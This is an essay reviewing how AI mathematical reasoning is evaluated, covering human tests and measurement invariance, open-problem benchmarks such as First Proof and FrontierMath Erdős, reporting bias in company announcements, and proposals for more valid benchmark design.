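*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues against interpreting models' scores on human tests as evidence of human traits. It compares such a score to the number a heart-rate monitor might display when strapped to a robot arm, which has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate a test's questions using answers from a particular group of people, which does not include language models. The trait may not apply to models either, because psychologists defined it by observing how people differ from one another.

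The claim that a test works in the same way for two groups has a technical name, measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues write the score on one question as

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

where *ξ* (xi) is the test-taker's true ability, *λ* (lambda) measures how strongly the score depends on that ability, *α* is a baseline and *ε* is noise. Strict invariance means that people and models of equal ability have the same chance of getting any particular score. Suppose that, at the same level of ability, 30% of people and 95% of models get a long multiplication right, while 60% of people and 20% of models solve a certain puzzle. A test made up mostly of multiplications would then rate the models above people who are just as able. Nobody can observe the true ability, so in practice researchers estimate *α* and *λ* separately for each group and see whether they differ.

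Invariance may well fail in mathematics, as o3-mini's trouble with the easy grasshopper puzzle suggests, though one anecdote is weak evidence.

Tests may also work differently for different models. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 questions about law in MMLU and 303 about chemistry, so training a model on legal questions could raise its overall score considerably, but it would be absurd to say that this had raised its general intelligence. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models but object to treating the score as a measurement of a trait.

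Tests built specifically for models are hard to calibrate. Psychologists calibrate a test on a representative sample of people, but nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them variations on a few originals. By the time researchers have calibrated a test, newer models may behave differently.

An older objection to using human tests is that developers can prepare for them. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that a programmer who knows what kind of puzzle an intelligence test contains can work out the solution and write it into a program. Thomas Evans did much the same in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY. Chollet recommended using the methods of psychometrics to design new tests rather than reusing the human ones.

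In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people. The questionnaires measure sexism, racism and moral values by asking how far someone agrees with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." Rewording the statements changed most models' answers little, but reversing the order of the answer options changed them a lot. With the order reversed, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire.

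The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. The rank correlation between sexism and racism scores, for example, was 0.47. This is weak support, because with 17 models a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. But the scores did not match how the models behaved when Jung and colleagues had them write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Models that appeared less sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations. This may be because an openly offensive statement triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

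The mismatch shows the risk of relying on networks of correlations. An evaluator who looked only at how the questionnaires related to one another would have concluded that they worked. Freiesleben's procedure should reveal the problem, but only if the evaluator checks the scores against behaviour in the second step.

The result is less relevant to mathematics tests. On a questionnaire, a model gives opinions, which may have little to do with its behaviour, whereas on a mathematics test it has to do some mathematics. A model that gets 95% on a school exam has answered 95% of the exam correctly. The objections of Sühr and colleagues apply to the further conclusion that it has the same ability as a student who scores 95%.

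### Mathematics in "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of human abilities more freely. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten abilities from CHC theory, each worth up to ten points. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory, and Olawale Salaudeen, who also co-wrote the paper against using human tests.

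Mathematical ability has five areas worth two points each. A model gets one point for basic skill and two for proficiency.

| Area | Basic skill | Proficiency | Score that normally earns both points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations with numbers of up to five digits | Simple word problems | Over 95% on GSM8K | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra | US college admission test (SAT) | School competitions | Over 90% on the algebra problems in MATH | 1 | 2 |
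| Geometry | SAT | School competitions | Over 95% on the geometry problems in MATH | 0 | 2 |
| Probability | SAT | Undergraduate calculations | None given | 1 | 2 |
| Calculus | First advanced school course | Second advanced school course and functions of several variables | None given | 0 | 2 |

The benchmark thresholds count only if the model also passes checks for memorisation and robustness. Probability and calculus have only example questions, so evaluators have to judge for themselves whether a model is proficient. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. But two evaluators may then give the same model different scores.

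This approach takes a list of abilities from CHC theory but not the relations between them. In people, fluid reasoning strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI systems, so they give all ten abilities the same weight. That caution avoids part of the objection to human tests. But much of the decades of evidence behind CHC theory is about how human abilities relate to one another, so it does little to show what a model's ten points in mathematics mean.

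GPT-5's results show why the relations between abilities matter. It got seven points for reasoning but only four for working memory, though the two are closely correlated in people. Freiesleben cites this work, by Hendrycks and colleagues, among the studies that suggest such a mismatch. Under his procedure, an evaluator would have to decide whether the tests are faulty or the theory of human abilities doesn't fit GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues report an uneven profile without making that choice.

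The ten points for mathematics also don't measure mathematical reasoning as a whole. Reasoning about unfamiliar problems has its own ten points, although advanced mathematics requires both abilities, according to the paper. The narrow CHC ability "general sequential reasoning", or deduction, is listed under both. Someone who wanted a score for mathematical reasoning would have to combine parts of the two and choose the weights.

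A model can get full marks on GSM8K and MATH without writing a proof, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten out of ten for mathematical ability despite its low score for advanced proofs on IMO-Bench. These two scores are compatible because the ten-point scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, and few such adults could write those proofs. However, Hendrycks and colleagues also call GPT-5's mathematical capabilities "exceptional", which the scale cannot show, since GPT-5 and the much stronger models of late 2026 would all score ten.

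## Does solving open problems measure mathematical reasoning better than a test does?

Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which of them is better or how fast they are improving. By September 2026 this had happened to Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to a Chinese news article, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Evaluators who wanted something harder turned to research problems that were unsolved or had unpublished solutions.

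A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, because no solution exists yet. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, open problems also test directly whether AI can advance a field of research, which is what people ultimately want to know.

Evaluators have no answer key for an open problem. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, Epoch AI therefore chose problems that call for an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such graph exists, nobody can earn the point. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10–40% of these problems are unsolvable, so a perfect solver might score only 60%.

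### Solved but unpublished problems

Research mathematicians run the First Proof project, which asks colleagues for results they have proved but not published. A model cannot look up the proofs, although the problems are not strictly open. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

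Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors tried the problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of the ten. The organisers dropped two other candidates after AI systems connected them to published results. The test therefore measured performance on problems that leading models had already failed to solve in a quick attempt, and the systems would probably have scored higher on unpublished results in general.

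The organisers ran the systems themselves, for up to 24 hours and without human help. Thirty experts then refereed 39 proofs without knowing which system had written them. A proof passed if it needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to make without a further check.

Seven of the ten problems had a passing proof from at least one system. The best system was ProofCouncil, an academic system that is built around an OpenAI model and can consult other companies' models when it gets stuck. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed six or seven problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro alone passed four or five. The scores are ranges because some proofs were on the border between needing minor and major revisions. With only ten problems, a referee's decision about one proof can change the score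 by ten percentage points.

One problem was about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he set a variant that his published theorem did not cover. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve it fairly quickly, but thought someone who didn't know the proof might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. Several solutions reused his terminology, and even his labels, without citing him.

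Schwartz's estimate shows how much the difficulty of a research problem depends on what the solver has read. A model that has read most of the literature may find such a problem easier than almost any person would, even if it is no better at inventing proofs. But the systems did not always rely on a closely related result. One system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem about random processes that had taken its contributors four or five weeks. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks while spending a third of his time on it.

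ProofCouncil also solved nine problems in the third batch, in October 2026, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. According to First Proof, ProofCouncil had solved seven in June and OpenAI's model of the time had solved five, at higher costs of $3,200 and $117 respectively. The October problems were new, so an easier set could explain some of the improvement, although the organisers now allowed problems whose human proofs ran to 12 pages. They had also begun to subtract points for wrong solutions, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof.

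### Open problems on a fixed budget

Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Anyone who settled one of them could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a program can check the result. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no human help or internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In the first results, from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable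 5 or Fable 5.1.

Epoch AI also gave Astra extra attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, including the official ones, it settled five conjectures.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
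| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number is smaller in the second. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some large set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

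This disproof does not count towards the 3%, because it cost $405 and the limit was $300. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored 4%. Across all attempts, Astra settled 7% of the conjectures, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on them, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

The difference between 3% and 0% is only two problems. A model with a 3% chance of settling each conjecture would fail on all 68 about one time in eight (0.97⁶⁸). The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra was ahead. It settled problem 74 in six out of six attempts and problem 126 in four out of four, while the other four models failed all eight of their attempts at these two problems.

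By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. The total includes solutions that people and companies found outside the benchmark's rules, so it does not mean that any model scored 25% (17 ÷ 68).

### Famous conjectures and mass production

Some of AI's results in 2026 were far more famous than anything in an ordinary test. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing conjecture in algebra. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced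 more results, including solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183.

OpenAI's October release was much larger. According to *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the results came from an internal model and took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 problems that the model was given. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8.

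The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger claim that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models.

The October release supports several success rates, depending on what counts as a success.

| What counts as a success | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
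|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 6% |
| A complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

The Lean figure is lowest partly because OpenAI had not finished translating its proofs. Over the first few days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

The figure of three hours per result leaves out failed attempts. If those attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computation for each problem it had something to publish on (4,000 × 3 ÷ 372).

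### Why 3% is compatible with famous proofs

AI can settle some of the best-known questions in mathematics and yet score 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, partly because a low success rate can still produce many solutions. A model that solved 3% of 4,000 problems would have 120 solutions to announce, and readers who saw only those could easily conclude that it solved almost everything.

The choice of problems also matters. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. They make an exception for problems such as the unit distance conjecture, which many mathematicians had studied. Bloom estimated that AI had already solved three to five problems as important as the 68 in the benchmark, which could not include them because they were no longer open.

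Sometimes a model could have solved a problem earlier if anyone had asked it. After OpenAI announced its August results, users got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove one of them, the existence of "nonsofic" groups, in ordinary chat windows. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an observer who concludes that asking the right question is often the main obstacle. However, these users had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed and which way the question had turned out.

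FrontierMath Erdős also requires more than a proof that mathematicians would accept, because the proof must be written in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that found the same argument during the benchmark would probably have run out of money before finishing the Lean version, and scored zero.

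The systems and the amount of human involvement differed too. OpenAI's October results came from an internal model, not from the version of Astra that Epoch AI tested. Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with the models that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while no one could help Astra during the benchmark.

### The missing denominator

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao discussed how hard it is to learn about AI's abilities from announced successes. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise four shortcomings from his lecture and add one of their own:

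1. **Reporting bias.** Companies announce successes but not failures, so outsiders do not know the success rate. Tao's complaint amounts to having a numerator without a denominator.
2. **Costs.** Companies often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used.
3. **Human help.** Mathematicians may have guided the model towards the solution, and outsiders usually cannot see the prompts.
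4. **Contamination.** Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.
5. **Comparison.** Developers do not test different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which models could have done the same.

OpenAI's August announcement is an example of reporting bias. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many. The October release disclosed how many problems OpenAI had tried and estimated the computation used. But it included the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders still could not judge how much guidance the model had received on the rest.

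Contamination matters because a model can appear to solve a problem when it has only found a published solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In fact, the model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about when he listed the problems as open. Finding the solutions was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than at proving theorems.

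### What a fixed set of problems can repair

FrontierMath Erdős directly addresses four of the five shortcomings. Everyone can see which problems a model failed to solve and how much it was allowed to spend. Nobody helps the model, and every model attempts the same conjectures under the same rules. Contamination is harder to prevent, because a problem stops being open as soon as someone solves it.

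This was not yet a difficulty in October, because the newest model Epoch AI had tested had a training cutoff in June, before anyone had solved any of the 68. For later models, Epoch AI can remove the problems solved before their training ended and compare all models on the rest. Removing the 17 solved by late October would leave 51 and lower Astra's official score from 3% to 0%, because both conjectures that counted toward it would be gone. The comparison would be fair, but the remaining problems would be harder on average, and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

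Even with a fixed set, the score depends on what the set's makers count as a problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) reports that an AI agent resolved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it was run on. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine were separate formal statements from seven problems, some of them only parts or variants, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

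Bloom's 68 conjectures also reflect his own interests and those of Erdős, and they leave out much of modern mathematics. Seven are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new idea could conceivably settle several of them. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, although mathematicians might regard that as a definitive result about the conjecture.

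Scores of zero are the hardest to interpret. People can solve school problems, but the proof of an open conjecture may be slightly beyond the model or beyond anyone alive. Four models scored 0% on FrontierMath Erdős, which does not mean that they are equally good at mathematics, and an easier test would separate them better. First Proof avoids some of this difficulty because every problem has a human proof of known length.

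### Work that these problems leave out

All these evaluations start with a question that a person has already chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but they know of no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can do it. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, finds that it is often much harder to discover what the crucial lemmas of a proof should be than to prove them. (A lemma is an intermediate result.)

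Open problems test some of this indirectly. A model that writes a long proof must usually find its own lemmas and occasionally invent a useful definition. But it does so to answer a question that mathematicians already consider worth asking. Grading the proof doesn't require judging whether the model could have thought of the question, or whether a theory it proposed would still be useful in twenty years.

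Explanation is easier to assess. In the June test, the referees often complained that AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". In October, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but about a third of its solutions received a negative average score for exposition. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) sets out separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so readers can distinguish these weaknesses from errors in the proofs.

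Lean cannot supply this kind of judgement. Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 uses a sequence of matrices (rectangular arrays of numbers). While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. The rewriting added nothing to Astra's score, because the Lean proof was already correct, but it may help other mathematicians use the idea.

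### Is one famous proof enough?

Someone might argue that the success rate hardly matters, because an AI system that answers a question mathematicians have failed to answer for decades can obviously do mathematics, however many other questions it gets wrong. Similarly, Epoch AI calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research.

A proof should be judged differently from an answer on a multiple-choice test, because repeated guessing will eventually produce a correct answer but not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A thousand failed attempts would make the proof more expensive but no less correct. A low success rate on open problems isn't a sign of poor ability either. If a person settled two of Bloom's 68 conjectures in a few months, other mathematicians would be deeply impressed, even with the other 66 unsettled.

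The range of results strengthens the reply. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described AI's greatest mathematical successes as answers to Paul Erdős's unusual problems. By the end of November, AI had contributed to major results in most broad areas of mathematics. One lucky match between a problem and a known technique could not explain hundreds of successes.

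These successes do not show what kind of ability produced them. Howlett describes a First Proof solution in which an AI system carried out a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. An evaluator who defines mathematical reasoning as inventing new ideas might give such work little credit. The work is excellent evidence if the definition includes finding and completing a difficult argument, and mathematicians have long made important discoveries by combining known methods.

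A famous proof is much less useful to someone deciding whether to try a model on their own problem, because they need to know how often the model fails. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution from Astra costs about $10,000, based on a 3% success rate at $300 per attempt. That may be cheap for an important theorem, but a mathematician with one problem and $300 to spend would probably not get a solution.

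The missing denominator also means there is no human score to compare with Astra's 3% on Bloom's 68 conjectures. Nobody has counted how many mathematicians tried the conjectures, or how many years they spent on them before giving up.

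## What do benchmark makers do about the gap, and what would narrow it?

Open problems are too few and too hard to replace ordinary tests, so most benchmark makers still collect questions with known answers and name the score after an ability. In November 2025, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and also assessed GSM8K. Their review gives the best available picture of how carefully benchmark makers connect their questions to the ability they name.

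### What the 445 benchmarks had in common

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model and then human reviewers removed papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, and 29 experts answered a fixed list of questions about the remaining 445.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
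|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use exact matching for at least part of the score | 81.3% |
| Offer evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compare results with those of similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Choose at least some items by random sampling | 17.1% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Exact matching gives credit only if the answer is the same as the reference answer, so it cannot mark proofs.

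Of the benchmarks reviewed, 78.2% gave a definition, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that people use the same word, such as "harmlessness", for different things. Only about 41% of the benchmarks (78.2% × 52.2%) therefore had a definition that most people would accept. This may be why Bean, Hafner and colleagues say in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that about half of the papers lacked a clear definition.

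The reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within its own definition in about 96% of cases. But a paper that defines its subject broadly can make broad claims without contradicting itself, even if its questions cover only a small part of that definition.

Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed on 68% of the answers on average. Bean and colleagues also report kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. For a yes-or-no question, their kappa is 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed. The reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined what it measured only 53.7% of the time, so kappa was 0.07, barely better than chance. The figure of 78.2% is therefore much less certain than it looks. Agreement was also low on whether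 the makers had assessed their benchmark's validity (kappa 0.31).

The sample covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024 about text and images. It leaves out benchmarks in specialised journals and those that AI companies release without peer review, so it offers little evidence about tests such as FrontierMath that organisations publish themselves. The automatic screening may also have missed some papers, since in a trial on 50 papers it found eight of the nine that belonged in the review.

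### Four recommendations that bear on the gap

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Four concern reused data, contamination, statistics and error analysis. The other four deal directly with how an ability becomes a score.

Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, say what it includes and what they have left out, and measure its parts separately. If nobody agrees on a definition, it helps to say what the ability is not, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

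**Measuring only the intended ability.** Suppose a mathematics benchmark accepts answers only in a strict data format. A model that can solve 80% of the problems but gets the format right only 90% of the time will score about 72%. The makers could test formatting separately, by giving the model answers to put into the format, or let the model try again after a formatting error.

Benchmark makers should sample from the full range of possible questions, either at random or with a fixed share from each part of the range. A small representative set can support a broader conclusion than a large set of questions that were easy to find.

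Benchmark makers should justify the claim that their benchmark measures the ability it names. They should explain how they got from the definition of the ability to the questions and the scoring rule, compare their benchmark with similar ones, and state its limitations.

One academic who reviewed the study called the recommendations "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper", applied to AI. Ignorance is therefore probably not the main reason so few benchmarks follow them all. Many of the steps take time, and a benchmark can become popular without them.

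### Asking for a reason behind every choice

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic procedure, evidence-centred benchmark design, adapted from a method for designing school tests. Benchmark makers first state who will use the results and for what purpose, then work through five groups of decisions.

| Part of the design | Question for a mathematics benchmark |
|---|---|
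| Capability | Does "mathematical reasoning" include writing proofs? |
| Content | Why would contest problems reveal this ability? |
| Adaptation | Do the instructions and test conditions suit every model? |
| Assembly | How do the makers select 200 questions from a larger pool, and are 200 enough? |
| Evidence | Why does a correct final answer count as evidence of reasoning? |

For each part, the makers describe their choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. Most benchmark papers already describe the choices, but justifying them is harder. For example, makers may ask for whole-number answers because they are easy to mark, but that doesn't show that the answers reveal mathematical reasoning.

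Liu and colleagues tried the procedure on three language benchmarks and found many missing justifications. The makers often chose a scoring method because it was standard or because earlier work had used it. HELM is a large collection of tests. Its makers reused BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, to measure social bias, among other things, without explaining why the questions would reveal it. SuperGLUE's makers treated causal reasoning as part of "general language understanding" without explaining the connection. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, so they may have missed explanations published elsewhere.

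This procedure is good at exposing missing reasons, but a plausible reason can still be wrong. Someone has to look at how models answered the questions to find out.

### What results for individual questions reveal

Most developers publish one score per benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should also publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and the score for that response. To demonstrate this, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

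Benchmark makers can use such data to find bad questions. A simple measure of an item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between success on that item and the score on the rest of the test. It should be positive, and a negative value can mean that the answer key is wrong. In a sample from MMLU, one question had a discrimination of 0.84, while two others were near zero or negative. This check might have drawn attention to some of the errors in FrontierMath earlier, although it cannot find errors in problems that no model gets right.

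Item-level data can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. One part of an older benchmark, bAbI, is meant to test simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped about 1,000 such questions by which models got them right, questions in the same group mostly had the same answer. In one group every answer was "sheep", and in another nearly every answer was "wolf", which is a natural guess for what an animal fears. Models apparently differed partly in which animal they tended to name, and the overall score would not have shown this.

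Some scores of zero are technical failures. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compared HELM's official results with its own reruns. On one reasoning test, the official responses from the model Pythia were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored low, but above zero.

Makers of a new benchmark can also compare it with existing ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) released responses and scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Such a comparison would be less helpful for mathematics, because Desai and colleagues, like Epoch AI, found it hard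 to use correlations to distinguish benchmarks of different capabilities.

### Two honest repairs

Suppose a benchmark called "Mathematical Reasoning" consists of 200 questions from public contests and textbooks. Models get one attempt at each, without tools, and a program checks the final answer.

Benchmark makers can easily narrow the gap by renaming a "mathematical reasoning" benchmark "Contest and textbook mathematics: final answers" and stating the test conditions next to the score. They need no new questions, and the old scores remain correct. The benchmark may get less attention, since "mathematical reasoning" sounds more important. Readers who want to know about proofs will still need another source, because the benchmark checks only final answers.

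The expensive repair is to keep the broad name and collect the evidence for it.

| Addition | What it would reveal | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A definition that lists the parts of the ability | What the makers mean by the name | Low: mostly discussion among experts |
| Questions sampled from every branch the definition covers | Whether the result depends on the choice of topics | Moderate: experts have to write and check questions |
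| Reworded versions of the questions | Whether success depends on familiar wording | Low to moderate: a model can draft them, but people must check the meaning and difficulty |
| Proof problems | Whether models can justify their conclusions | High: someone has to grade new proofs for every model |
| Separate scores with margins of error | Where a model is weak, and which differences could be chance | Low: a little extra calculation |

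In this invented example, two models take the repaired test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 88% | 84% |
| Reworded questions | 74% | 83% |
| Proofs | 35% | 60% |

Model A's four-point lead under the old scoring made it look better at mathematical reasoning, but with only 200 questions, a lead that small could easily be chance. If the two results are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 11 points. Model A probably also depends more on familiar wording, since it loses 14 points on the reworded questions and model B loses only one. If the new versions were simply harder, model B's score should have fallen further too. The proof results confirm that model A's small lead on the original questions was a poor guide to the rest of the ability.

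Proofs are by far the most expensive addition, judging by First Proof's panel of 30 referees. By contrast, Dekoninck and colleagues say that creating a monthly edition of MathArena's final-answer questions takes about $100 of computation and one day of human review.

A language model could grade the proofs more cheaply, but using only one brings a problem that extra questions cannot solve. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied AI judges that gave answers to general chat questions a mark from 0 to 5. Each judge tends to favour some systems over others. With an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the scores is

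*V*ₛ/(*V*ₛ + *V*ⱼ/*n*)

where *V*ₛ is the variance due to real differences between systems, *V*ⱼ is the variance due to judges favouring particular systems, and *n* is the number of judges. If *V*ₛ is 3 and *V*ⱼ is 2, one judge gives a reliability of 3/5 = 0.60 at best, while two judges can reach 3/4 = 0.75. Anand estimated a limit of 0.60 for one judge on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, or 0.80 when the judges came only from a panel of current models.

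Better marking instructions can improve reliability without adding judges. It took 18 judges to reach a reliability of 0.80 with a generic set, but three with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers. Proofs have clearer standards than chat answers, so the problem may be smaller in mathematics, but benchmark makers would have to check.

The makers can justify the broad name if the benchmark's parts cover the definition and the results match their predictions. High scores do not justify it, since a valid test can show that a model reasons badly. The makers should say in advance which results would count against the name, such as most models doing much worse on reworded questions. Freiesleben would also have them state how mathematical reasoning should relate to other abilities. Even then, "mathematical problem-solving" might be a more accurate name, because the test would still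 leave out forming concepts and choosing questions.

### Three objections

Critics can fairly say that filling in a checklist does not make a benchmark valid. Like Salaudeen and colleagues, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) rejects validity as a checklist, and Liu and colleagues worry that their own procedure will be treated as one. The reviewers' disagreement about definitions suggests that even a simple item is hard to answer consistently. Bean and colleagues ask makers to publish the completed checklist and explain each item they skipped, which at least gives readers something to dispute. A vague sentence can also satisfy a requirement to "discuss limitations" more easily than one that calls for a result, such as a score on reworded questions.

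*Measuring the Re-executability of Published Molecular Docking Claims* (2026) examined 236 papers from another field, in which researchers use computers to predict how molecules bind to proteins. The papers' reporting did not become more complete between 2021 and 2026. Guidelines and checklists had been published, but the guidelines the study cites date from 2025 and 2026, so they had little time to influence most of the papers.

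Contamination is a more serious worry, since developers may train on published questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers could use public questions to filter their training data, but this helps only if they choose to do it. Its stronger suggestions are that makers keep some questions hidden, give access only to verified researchers, or publish everything after a delay. Makers who keep their questions private, as Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath, could still publish which numbered problems each model solved. Outsiders could then calculate each problem's discrimination, but they would need to see the questions and answers to find a flaw like the one in bAbI.

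MathArena publishes its questions and the models' responses, but it regularly replaces the questions and retires each final-answer edition after three months. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models have almost always done about equally well on editions from before and after the models' release, so contamination seems to have had little effect. Replacing the questions requires steady funding, though, and MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition of final-answer questions because it could not afford to create and run it.

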